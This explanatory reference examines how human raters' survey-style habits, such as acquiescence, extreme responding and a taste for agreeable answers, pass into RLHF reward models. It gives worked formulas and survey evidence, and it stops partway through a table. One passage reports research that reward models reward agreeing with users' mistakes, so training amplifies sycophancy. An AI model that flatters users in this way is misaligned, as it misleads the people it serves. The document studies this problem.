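# How rater acquiescence and response styles propagate into reward models

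## How human ratings become a reward

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to score any answer. Developers use those scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The human judgments come from raters, who label, score or compare model answers, usually for pay. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend partly on habits that have little to do with the question. Some respondents have a response style, a tendency to use the answer options in a certain way whatever the question is about, such as agreeing with most statements or keeping to the ends or the middle of a scale. Some give whatever answer looks good. Raters may have such habits too, and a reward model learns from whatever raters enter.

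### Four ways to record a judgment

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their sourdough loaf came out flat and asks whether the dough rose for too long. Answer A agrees that it did and suggests a shorter rise. Answer B explains that a weak starter could also be the cause and gives a way to tell the two apart. A rater reads both and thinks B is somewhat better. The data the developer receives from this judgment depends on the question shown to the rater.

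On the simplest rating screen, raters see one answer and mark yes or no. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its raters filled in eleven yes-or-no labels, including whether an answer contained a hallucination (an invented fact), gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as one of the most common ways to collect feedback once a model is in public use.

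Raters can also score each answer. InstructGPT's raters gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The sourdough rater might give A a 3 and B a 4, or might give both a 4, in which case the scores wouldn't record a preference. This loss is common. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues found that raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

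A choice between two answers directly records the difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues collected these comparisons faster by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They trained their reward model on these comparisons and used the yes-or-no labels and quality scores as extra information. Lambert reports that this is still common practice.

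The last format adds preference strength, a rater's statement of how much better one answer is. NVIDIA's raters picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", which the developers coded from −3 to 3 with no zero. A seventh option covered pairs in which neither answer was valid. The developers left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. The sourdough rater would probably choose "slightly better" for B, but that preference strength may not reach the reward model. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic collected judgments on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer the rater preferred for training.

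Raters often disagree, so developers may combine several judgments and discard some. Any two of InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. NVIDIA's team collected three to five judgments per pair of responses, kept the three most similar, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded a pair with judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 because even the closest three spanned four points. It also discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the sample. The filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The filtering removes judgments that differ from the others, so a habit that most of the raters share remains in the data and looks like consensus.

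### Two training objectives

The developer now needs a rule that tells the reward model how wrong it is. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y when the prompt is x. If the rater gave the answer a score s, the usual rule is squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If the rater gave answer B a 4 and the reward model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss across the dataset. When several raters score the same answer, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the average of their scores, so any rating habit that shifts the average also shifts the score the model is trained to predict.

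If the rater made a choice, there is no score to predict. Developers then use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. The loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here "chosen" is the answer the rater preferred and "rejected" is the other one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the rater's choice.

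Say the reward model scores answer B one point above answer A. Then σ(1) is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer B. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The strength of each pull is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.27 for B and 0.73 for A. Over many raters, the pulls balance when the predicted share matches the real one, so the gap would settle at 1 if 73% of raters chose B. Only the gap enters the formula, so a habit that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't change the result.

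Preference strength can enter the same formula in two ways. Both use a number m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One version subtracts m from the gap before applying σ, so a stronger verdict requires a wider gap to reach the same loss. The other, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole loss by m, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data. With a gap of 1 and a verdict of "much better", the loss is 2.13 in the first version and 0.94 in the second, compared with 0.31 in the plain formula. In both versions, a rater who habitually clicks "much better" influences the reward model more than a colleague who clicks "slightly better" on the same pair.

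Neither objective has a clear lead in accuracy. The NVIDIA team compared them on the same prompts and answers, using RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Squared error on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, the plain Bradley-Terry loss 91.5% and the multiplied version 92.7%. The team trained its best model, which scored 94.1% in October 2024, first with squared error and then with the multiplied loss. Developers therefore have reason to use both, and one reward model can pick up the rater habits that matter for each kind of data.

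The developer trains the language model by having it answer many prompts, scoring each answer with the reward model, and adjusting the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model limits how much the language model can exploit errors in the reward.

### Habits that raters may bring

Five tendencies from survey research matter most here. The rating-task examples in the table are imagined cases, not findings.

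| Tendency | Meaning | In a survey | In a rating task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Saying yes or agreeing regardless of what the statement says | Agreeing that the town needs more parking and, a page later, that it has too much | Answering yes to "Does this answer follow the instruction?" almost every time |
| Extreme responding | Choosing the ends of a scale | Filling a page of 1-to-5 questions with 1s and 5s | Calling every preferred answer "much better" |
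| Midpoint responding | Choosing the middle of a scale | Marking "neither agree nor disagree" on most questions | Giving nearly every answer 3 out of 5 |
| Social desirability | Giving the answer that others would approve of | Claiming to have voted after staying at home | Preferring the more cautious answer because the blunt one seems wrong to endorse |
| Satisficing | Giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of the most accurate one | Picking the first reasonable option in a long list | Reading the opening lines of both answers and choosing on that basis |

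The first three are response styles in the strict sense, since they don't depend on what the question says. Social desirability does, because a rater has to read the question to know which answer looks good. Satisficing is about effort, and it can show up as one of the others because agreeing is often the least work.

Researchers model extreme and midpoint responding either as opposite ends of one trait or as two separate traits (Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra, 2025, *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles*). Under the two-trait view, a person could favour 1s, 3s and 5s and rarely choose 2 or 4. A scale with an even number of options has no midpoint (*The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, 2022), so a hesitant rater on NVIDIA's six-option scale would have to settle for "slightly better".

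*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (2025) cites questionnaire research suggesting that response styles are stable over time and consistent across topics. If raters' styles are also stable, this is a bigger problem for reward models than for polls. A poll asks perhaps a thousand people each question once, so one person's habits have little effect on the result. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had comparison data for 33,000 prompts. If the contractors had split the ranking evenly, each would have handled about 800 prompts, with the same habits each time.

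### Is preference collection a survey?

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that rating model responses is largely like answering a survey. A rating screen, like a web survey, gives a person a question and a fixed set of options. In both cases the researcher needs accurate answers from people whose judgments represent those of the relevant population. Survey researchers divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, integrating it into a judgment, and mapping that judgment onto the options. A rater comparing two responses about sourdough decides what "better" means, recalls something about bread, weighs A against B, and chooses the button that fits their judgment. A tired rater may put less effort into retrieval and integration, and a rater who avoids the ends of scales distorts the mapping from judgment to option.

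D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. It resembles a survey because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and moderation because it decides what a model may say. They find that current pipelines fall short of established survey standards on several counts, including construct validity (whether a question measures what its author means it to measure) and the definition of the population whose views should count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) express a similar position in the title of their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.

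Rating tasks differ from surveys most in what they ask about. A survey mostly asks what respondents think, do or own, while a rating task asks about a text. Whether a weak starter can flatten a loaf is a matter of fact, so a developer can mix in questions with known answers and catch raters who get them wrong. A respondent's opinion of the mayor can't be checked this way. A plain choice between A and B also contains no statement to agree with, so acquiescence has no obvious way to affect it.

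Unlike survey respondents, raters are told in advance what counts as good behaviour, as D'Alonzo and colleagues stress. Telling poll respondents what to value would ruin the poll. Raters also judge similar items again and again, often until they choose to stop, whereas a survey has a set number of questions. Habit and fatigue therefore probably affect ratings more than survey answers.

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. They reply that human feedback often asks for something close to a personal opinion, such as which of two answers is more helpful, and that wording and context can most easily influence answers to opinion questions. This seems right, so the analogy should hold strongly for helpfulness, tone or offensiveness but only weakly for arithmetic, which developers can often check without a rater.

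Still, the survey analogy supplies hypotheses, and its proponents present them as such. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey professionals, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list acquiescence, satisficing and social desirability as known survey problems and then ask whether labels show the same issues. As part of their answer, they cite a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, who randomly assigned raters to label tweets as offensive or hateful using one of five task designs. Depending on the design, raters labelled 52% to 59% of tweets offensive and 27% to 34% hateful. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed by two or three percentage points in accuracy, so the choice of screen layout affected the trained models. The experiment used tweet labels and classifiers, so it makes a similar effect in reward models plausible but does not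 measure it.

### How little laboratories disclose

Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the data behind commercial models. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases are NVIDIA's. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown. Researchers therefore rely on what companies publish. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's reports and product documents from 2017 onward and judged current disclosure insufficient to meaningfully evaluate deployed systems.

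The missing details are the ones that response styles depend on. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions that every pipeline involves, including how to select raters, how to word the instructions, which answer format to use and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all. Polling, by contrast, has moved toward more disclosure. Since 2014, members of the American polling association's Transparency Initiative have agreed to disclose the wording and order of their questions and how they recruited respondents. The five AI papers that Eckman and colleagues picked out for documenting their rating tasks well, including InstructGPT's, all date from 2020 to 2022.

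To tell whether a rater is acquiescent or favors the ends of the rating scale, a researcher needs the rater's individual answers, an identifier that links them, and the exact question the rater was asked. A dataset that lists only the preferred and rejected model responses in each pair contains none of these.

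## Which rater tendencies survive in a reward model

Some of a rater's habits disappear when the rater compares two answers, while others pass into the reward at full strength. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the habit is tied to the text of the answer. A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, so it can learn that answers of a certain kind tend to win, but not that one rater was strict or that an answer appeared first on the screen.

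### Splitting a score into its parts

Write s for the score that rater j gives to answer i:

s_ij = a_j + b_j·q_i + c_j·f_i + e_ij

Here a_j is the rater's leniency, which is negative for a strict rater. The answer's quality is q_i, and b_j is how widely the rater spreads scores for a given difference in quality. Another feature of the answer, such as whether it agrees with the user (1 if so, 0 if not), is f_i, and c_j is how many points the rater adds for it. The last term is random error.

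Now subtract the rater's score for answer A from the same rater's score for answer B:

s_Bj − s_Aj = b_j(q_B − q_A) + c_j(f_B − f_A) + (e_Bj − e_Aj)

A rater's leniency cancels out when we compare their scores for two answers, but their scale use stretches or shrinks the quality gap. Their preference for a particular feature also remains, unless both answers have that feature to the same degree.

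In the sourdough example, suppose A agrees with the user and has a true quality of 4, B has a true quality of 5, and there is no random error. A rater with a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.3 scores them 4.8 and 5.5. A stricter rater with a = −1 and the same b and c scores them 3.3 and 4.0. Both put B ahead by 0.7, which is 0.3 less than the true gap because both add 0.3 for agreement. If c were 1.5, A would score half a point higher than B.

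The combined equation is original to this reference, but its parts come from published models. The worked numbers below are also original unless a source is named. The model in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the quality gap by each rater's sensitivity. The paper also describes an earlier model, BARP, in which each rater has a personal bonus, the c_j term, for items from a particular group.

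Leniency was known to cancel out in paired comparisons before reward models existed. British exam boards need to know whether the same grade requires equally good work at each board. Examiners used to judge another board's script as above, at or below their memory of their own board's standard, so the verdict depended on how strict each examiner was. The boards later asked examiners which of two scripts was better. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, follows a 1978 proof by Andrich and uses the same subtraction to show that this removes the effect of examiners' severity.

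Bramley's argument requires the examiners to share, at least roughly, one idea of what makes a script better. If they don't, their disagreement is in c_j, which subtraction doesn't remove. He also notes that a middle option such as "same standard" causes problems because some judges use it far more broadly than others. The comparison studies he reviewed allowed no ties, and some told examiners to toss a coin if they couldn't decide. A tie button on a rating screen would reintroduce midpoint responding.

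To get from scores to choices, suppose that the rater picks whichever answer leaves the better impression. With the usual assumption about the random errors, the probability that rater j picks B is

σ(b_j(q_B − q_A) + c_j(f_B − f_A))

The quantity inside the brackets is in logits (log-odds), where 0 is an even chance and 1 is a 73% chance. In this formula, b_j describes the rater's sensitivity, meaning how reliably their choices follow the quality gap. It no longer describes scale use, because extreme and midpoint responding don't affect a plain choice between answers. Someone who stretches every score away from the middle still ranks the same answer higher.

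### When leniency returns

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes a rater's leniency only if the same person scored both. Suppose a strict rater, who scores one point too low (a = −1), judges the better answer, whose true quality is 5. A lenient rater, who scores one point too high (a = +1), judges the worse answer, whose true quality is 4. The dataset then has a 4 for the better answer and a 5 for the worse one, and a reward model that fits those scores ranks the worse answer higher. Converting the scores into a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer doesn't help, because the worse answer has the higher score and becomes the chosen one.

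Scale use can do the same. Suppose one rater halves every score's distance from the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale and another increases it by half. The first rates a true 6 as a 5, and the second rates a true 5 as a 5.5.

The effect of rater leniency depends on how answers are assigned to raters. If leniency is normally distributed across raters with a standard deviation of one point, and each answer goes to one randomly chosen rater, the ratings will reverse a true one-point gap between two answers 24% of the time. Averaging three raters per answer reduces this to 11%. Under random assignment, leniency therefore adds noise, so the developer needs more data, but it doesn't favour any kind of answer.

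Raters aren't always assigned to answers at random. For example, a lenient team might score all the answers from a new, chattier version of a chatbot after a stricter team scored the old version's. The text of an answer then predicts how lenient its rater was. The reward model can fit the extra points only by attributing them to features of the text, so it may learn to score chatty answers higher. In that dataset, leniency behaves like c_j, and adding raters to each team would not remove its effect.

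A developer can avoid most of this by having the same person score every answer to a prompt. Wang and colleagues report that each of NVIDIA's raters saw both responses and scored both before choosing between them. A rater's leniency then shifts both scores together. A shift shared by every answer to a prompt also has no effect on the ideal result of the next training step. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the standard formula for that result. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to every r multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

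On a yes-or-no screen, acquiescence takes the place of a_j because it moves every answer toward yes. It also hides differences between answers. Suppose a neutral rater would say yes to one answer 73% of the time and to another 27% of the time. A rater whose acquiescence adds 3 logits would say yes to them 98% and 88% of the time. The better answer still gets more yeses, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10.

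### Habits that change the size of the gap

Suppose answer B is truly better than answer A by 1 logit, raters lean by 1 logit toward whichever answer comes first, and the developer randomises the order. When B comes first, its log-odds are 2 and raters choose it 88% of the time. When B comes second, the two effects cancel and raters choose it 50% of the time. Over both orders, raters choose B 69% of the time. The reward gap that matches this rate is log(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80, so the position preference has shrunk the gap by a fifth.

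Randomising the order in which answers are shown protects their ranking from raters' preference for the first answer. If two equally good answers each win 73% of the time when shown first and 27% when shown second, each wins 50% on average, so their rewards stay equal. With the same bias, a true reward gap of 3 shrinks to 2.61, but the better answer still ranks higher. If the developer always showed one model's answers first, the reward model could learn to reward that model's style for an advantage that came from position.

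There is little published evidence on how response order affects human raters. NVIDIA's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This gap may reflect quality as well as order, because the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% of tasks against 33.9%), and Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A cleaner test is to show raters the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such an experiment with human raters, using 15 pairs of answers for each of 25 instructions and the same pairs again in reverse order.

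Differences in rater sensitivity also shrink reward gaps. Shejole and colleagues put sensitivity on a scale from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to −1 for someone who picks the worse answer on purpose. The scale is arbitrary because doubling every reward and halving every sensitivity leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data determine only the product of the two. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the randomness in simulated choices has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so raters who would label a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time.

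Pooling raters with different sensitivities makes the learned gap smaller than their average sensitivity would give, especially when the true gap is large. If one rater has a sensitivity of 0.5, another has a sensitivity of 2, and the true gap is 1, the first picks the better answer 62% of the time and the second 88%. Together they pick it 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.11, while their average sensitivity would give 1.25. At a true gap of 3, the pooled figure is 2.28, while the average would give 3.75. The Bradley-Terry model has to match the average of the raters' probabilities, and the sensitive rater's probability can't exceed 100%, so the less sensitive rater has more influence as the gap grows.

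Random clicking, the extreme case of careless rating, shrinks the reward gaps a model learns. If a fifth of all judgments are coin flips, a true reward gap of 1 becomes 0.78. Raters will then prefer even a perfect answer to a terrible one only 90% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2. Careless answers aren't always random, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction.

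Smaller reward gaps can distort training even when the order of responses is preserved, if some gaps shrink more than others. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty in the next training step. But if raters are decisive about code and hesitant about medical questions, the reward gaps will be wide for code and narrow for medicine, and training will push harder on code for reasons unrelated to how much quality varies there.

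Uneven sensitivity can even reverse the order. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, sensitivity depends on the pair as well as the rater, because some differences are easy to notice and others take careful reading. Xing constructs a case in which raters prefer the better answer in every pair and the Bradley-Terry model still ranks the answers wrongly. The following numbers reproduce it. Answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Sensitivity is 0.1 for A against B, 0.05 for A against C and 0.5 for B against C. Raters compare each pair 1,000 times:

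| Pair | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 525 | 475 |
| A against C | 525 | 475 |
| B against C | 622 | 378 |

Answer A beats both other answers but has only 1,050 wins in total. Answer B has 1,097, most of them from the one comparison that raters found easy. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

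Xing presents evidence that sensitivity varies. In a perceptual task, it differed about sixfold between people. In human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing found more circular patterns (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce. A model that gives each chatbot a single score can't reproduce these patterns. Uneven attention could explain them, but people's tastes could also be circular for other reasons.

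### Habits tied to what an answer contains

Suppose that two answers are equally good, one of them agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the agreeing answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This is enough to cancel a real advantage that would otherwise win 60% of comparisons. An answer that is better by 0.3 but disagrees with the user would lose 53% of the time.

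Adding raters with the same bias makes the estimate of the 0.41 bonus more precise but doesn't reduce the bonus. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8 with 100 judgments, and from 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000. Opposing tastes offset each other, so only the part that raters share enters the reward as a bonus. If half the raters lean 1 logit toward agreement and half lean 1 logit away from it, their tastes cancel between equally good answers and shrink a true gap of 1 to 0.80, exactly as a position preference does under random order.

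A tendency can survive in a reward model even if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If a fifth of judgments come from such raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a comforting answer, the share of all judgments favoring that answer rises from 50% to 53% and its reward rises by 0.12. This holds even if the raters work independently. Their figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect of stress on preference data.

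The next training step can enlarge such a bonus. By the formula above, a reward advantage multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(advantage/λ). With λ at 0.2, an advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer over the other by about 7.6. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when a bias toward agreement has this effect. They also found that public reward models favoured agreeing with a user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested.

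Agreement is only one candidate for f. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis, may win votes even when their information is no better, and that this effect is hard to disentangle from genuine preference. This is because, as Xing shows, a consistent taste for a format adds to the reward and fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal it. More generally, choices alone aren't enough to separate quality, sensitivity and such default tastes. For example, a developer has to decide whether brevity is part of quality, then run a test that varies brevity while holding quality constant.

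Examining individual pairs more closely won't reveal the bias either, because most preference datasets contain one label per pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a preference share between 30% and 70% to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels for a single pair, depending on the share and the confidence required. A 60% tilt shows up only across many pairs that share the feature, and a reward model learns from that kind of regularity.

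Personality researchers have tested something close to the main prediction, that comparisons remove acquiescence and leave social desirability. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) asked psychology students in Madrid to rate their agreement with sixty statements and to choose between the same statements in pairs. The researchers report that scores from the choices did not correlate with acquiescence. However, their measure of acquiescence was unreliable, and scores from the agreement ratings barely correlated with it either (0.03 to 0.19, against −0.03 to 0.11 for the choices), which weakens the support for the prediction.

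Their result for social desirability is clearer. Its correlation with agreeableness scores fell from 0.60 in the rating format to 0.44 in the choice format. The subtraction predicts this partial reduction, because social desirability cancels only if both options look equally good, and the pairs with agreeableness statements were among the worst matched. Bäckström and Björklund (2023) are more pessimistic in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*. In their simulations, long questionnaires that mixed positively and negatively worded statements recovered the same information in both formats, including social desirability.

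Comparisons could also make matters worse. The equation assumes that c_j is the same in every format. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges, language models used in place of human raters, by making the lower-quality answer sound more assertive. The judges changed their verdict far more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. Whether people do the same is unknown, but placing two answers side by side may well draw a rater's attention to a tone they would have ignored in a single answer.

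### Preference strength brings scale use back

Extreme responding has no effect when raters only choose the better answer, but it affects the reward model when they also rate how much better that answer is. Suppose ten raters split evenly between A and B. The five who prefer A always click "slightly better", and the five who prefer B always click "much better". If the loss multiplies each judgment by its strength, counting "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3, A gets a total weight of 5 and B gets 15. The reward model fits B's 75% share of the total weight, so it scores B 1.10 higher than A even though the vote was tied.

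If emphatic raters have the same tastes as everyone else, their extra weight mostly adds noise, because fewer people in effect decide each pair. If they also tend to like confident answers, that weight makes the reward model score confident answers higher, even though the raters' emphatic style is unrelated to the answers' content.

### Results by collection format

The table applies these results to each format. The entries for the two choice formats apply when one rater judges both answers and the answers appear in random order. Cells that name a source include a measurement, though some of these measurements come from questionnaires or perceptual tasks. The other cells are derived using only algebra.

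| Tendency | Yes-or-no label | Score for each answer | Plain choice | Choice with preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | Shrinks gaps in yes rates; adds noise if raters differ between answers | Adds noise if raters differ between answers; otherwise cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Acquiescence | Shrinks gaps in yes rates; adds noise if raters differ between answers | Same as leniency, if the scale asks for agreement | Cancels; Kreitchmann and colleagues found little or none in questionnaires | Cancels |
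| Extreme or midpoint responding | Can't occur | Rescales; adds noise if raters differ between answers | Cancels | Gives emphatic raters more weight; enters the reward if they share a taste |
| Low sensitivity or careless clicking | Rescales and adds noise; Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can also lean one way | Rescales and adds noise; Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can also move mean ratings | Rescales, and can reverse the order if it varies by pair; Xing found sixfold differences in a perceptual task | Rescales and adds noise |
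| Preference for the first position | Doesn't apply to answers shown alone | Doesn't apply to answers shown alone | Rescales; Wang and colleagues found a slight tilt to the second answer, perhaps due to quality | Rescales |
| Taste for a feature of the answer, including user-agreement bias and social desirability | Enters the reward | Enters the reward | Enters the reward; Shapira and colleagues found rewards for agreement, and Kreitchmann and colleagues found social desirability in questionnaire choices | Enters the reward, with extra weight from emphatic raters |

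## Yes-or-no questions and pre-filled labels

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, so it can affect ratings most when the screen asks a yes-or-no question. Preferring answers that endorse the user's beliefs is a different habit, because it depends on what the answer says.

### How large the habit is

Survey researchers detect acquiescence by presenting the same content in different wordings. One group sees a statement such as "I enjoy socializing", another sees "I don't enjoy socializing", and a third chooses between the two. If people responded only to the content, the same share of each group would agree with the first statement, disagree with the second, or choose the first over the second.

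In ten studies done by the late 1990s, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In eight other studies, agreement with a statement ran 14 points above the share who chose the same view in a forced choice. Seven studies gave people both a statement and its opposite, and 22% agreed with both while 10% disagreed with both. Together, the comparisons suggest that acquiescence has an average effect of about 10 percentage points.

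An effect of that size would barely change a comparison between two answers. A 10-point gap between wordings means each wording moves the result by about 5 points, or 0.2 logits. If neutral raters would say yes to one answer 73% of the time and to another 27% of the time, a 0.2-logit bias toward yes raises those rates to 77% and 31%, and the difference between the answers stays at 46 points.

Individual questions can show much more acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected their 2023 article, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, in a piece of the same name, but they stand by its main result that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people hold false political beliefs by up to 50%. Their surveys in the United States and China covered 53 questions, and each respondent saw either the original wording or its negation. On one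 question, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. Paying people for correct answers didn't solve the problem.

The size of the effect also depends on who is answering. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated part of this work in August 2025 on two online panels (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). The gap between wordings was 11.7 points on Lucid/Cint, the platform behind the original experiment, and 4.9 points on Bovitz–Forthright, which has a better record for response quality. On Lucid/Cint, the gap was widest among people who reported a postgraduate degree. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. The pattern was weaker but still present among those who passed every attention check. A company that selects raters by self-reported advanced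 degrees on a poorly vetted platform might likewise bring in more people who click yes without reading.

### Why people say yes

Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different expectations for paid raters.

One explanation for acquiescence is deference. Respondents may agree to be polite, or because the researcher seems to have higher status. Raters arguably have more reason to defer than survey respondents do, since the client decides whether to hire them again. If raters do defer, they should say yes more often when a statement seems to come from the client than when it comes from a stranger. The survey evidence is mixed. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many didn't. Cruz and colleagues found little support for a narrower version, in which educated people who vaguely remember an event defer to the researcher's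 account of it.

Low effort fits the survey findings better. People acquiesce more when a question is hard or they are tired, and those with weaker cognitive skills acquiesce more than others. If raters behave the same way, extra yeses should be more common late in a session and when the answer being rated is long or technical. However, people who care little about a topic, or who aren't confident in their opinion on it, acquiesce no more than others, which doesn't fit the low-effort explanation.

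Even a rater who is trying may lean toward yes, because people tend to test a claim by looking for reasons to believe it. A rater asked whether an answer is accurate may find a few correct sentences and stop before reaching the mistake. Survey researchers usually treat this kind of search as one way low effort produces a yes, but it also implies that raters who look for errors first should acquiesce less, even if they spend no more time on the task. A wrong answer padded with correct details should also pass more often than one without them.

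Acquiescence is only partly stable, so a developer can't rely on measuring each rater's tendency to agree once and subtracting it. The tendency correlates with itself at about 0.75 after a month and 0.35 after four years. Across different sets of agree-or-disagree questions answered on the same occasion, the average correlation is 0.34, and across sets of yes-or-no questions it is only 0.16. A rater's tendency to agree on questions about harm may therefore be a poor guide to the same rater's tendency on questions about accuracy.

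### Where rating work asks for a yes

Eckman and colleagues list "Is this content harmful?" and "Is this summary accurate?" among typical human-feedback questions, and InstructGPT's yes-or-no labels had the same form. A rubric, or checklist of things a good answer should do, is a series of such questions. Suppose one answer meets nine of ten criteria, another meets five, and a rater wrongly says yes to a fifth of the criteria each answer fails. On average, the scores become 9.2 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2 but the order stays the same.

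When a fault is rare, the direction of the question can matter a great deal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and raters judge perfectly except that they say yes 5% of the time when the answer should be no. If the question is "Is this harmful?", they flag all 20 harmful answers and 49 harmless ones, so most of the flags are wrong. If it is "Is this safe?", they pass one harmful answer and flag no harmless ones. A developer who filters training data by these labels gets very different data depending on the question, even though the raters' habit is the same.

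Mistaken yeses that fall on answers at random add noise to the reward and shrink the differences between answers' scores, but the low-effort explanation suggests that they aren't random. Suppose careful raters would mark 60% of simple answers and 60% of dense, technical answers as accurate, but a quarter of raters give up on the dense ones and click yes. Dense answers then get a yes 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels would score dense answers 0.44 logits higher than simple ones, although they are no more accurate. The reward would then include acquiescence, because acquiescence varies with the text of the answer. This is a prediction from survey findings, and none of the studies discussed here measured it.

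### Five layouts of one labelling task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), the tweet-labelling study mentioned earlier, comes closest to linking yes-or-no labels with a trained model, though it predates most current practice. In late 2022, the researchers recruited 917 raters in the United States through the crowdwork site Prolific to label 3,000 tweets. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each of the five layouts. The table gives the share of yes labels and the classifiers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on tweets with and without the label.

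| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Classifier accuracy, offensive | Classifier accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
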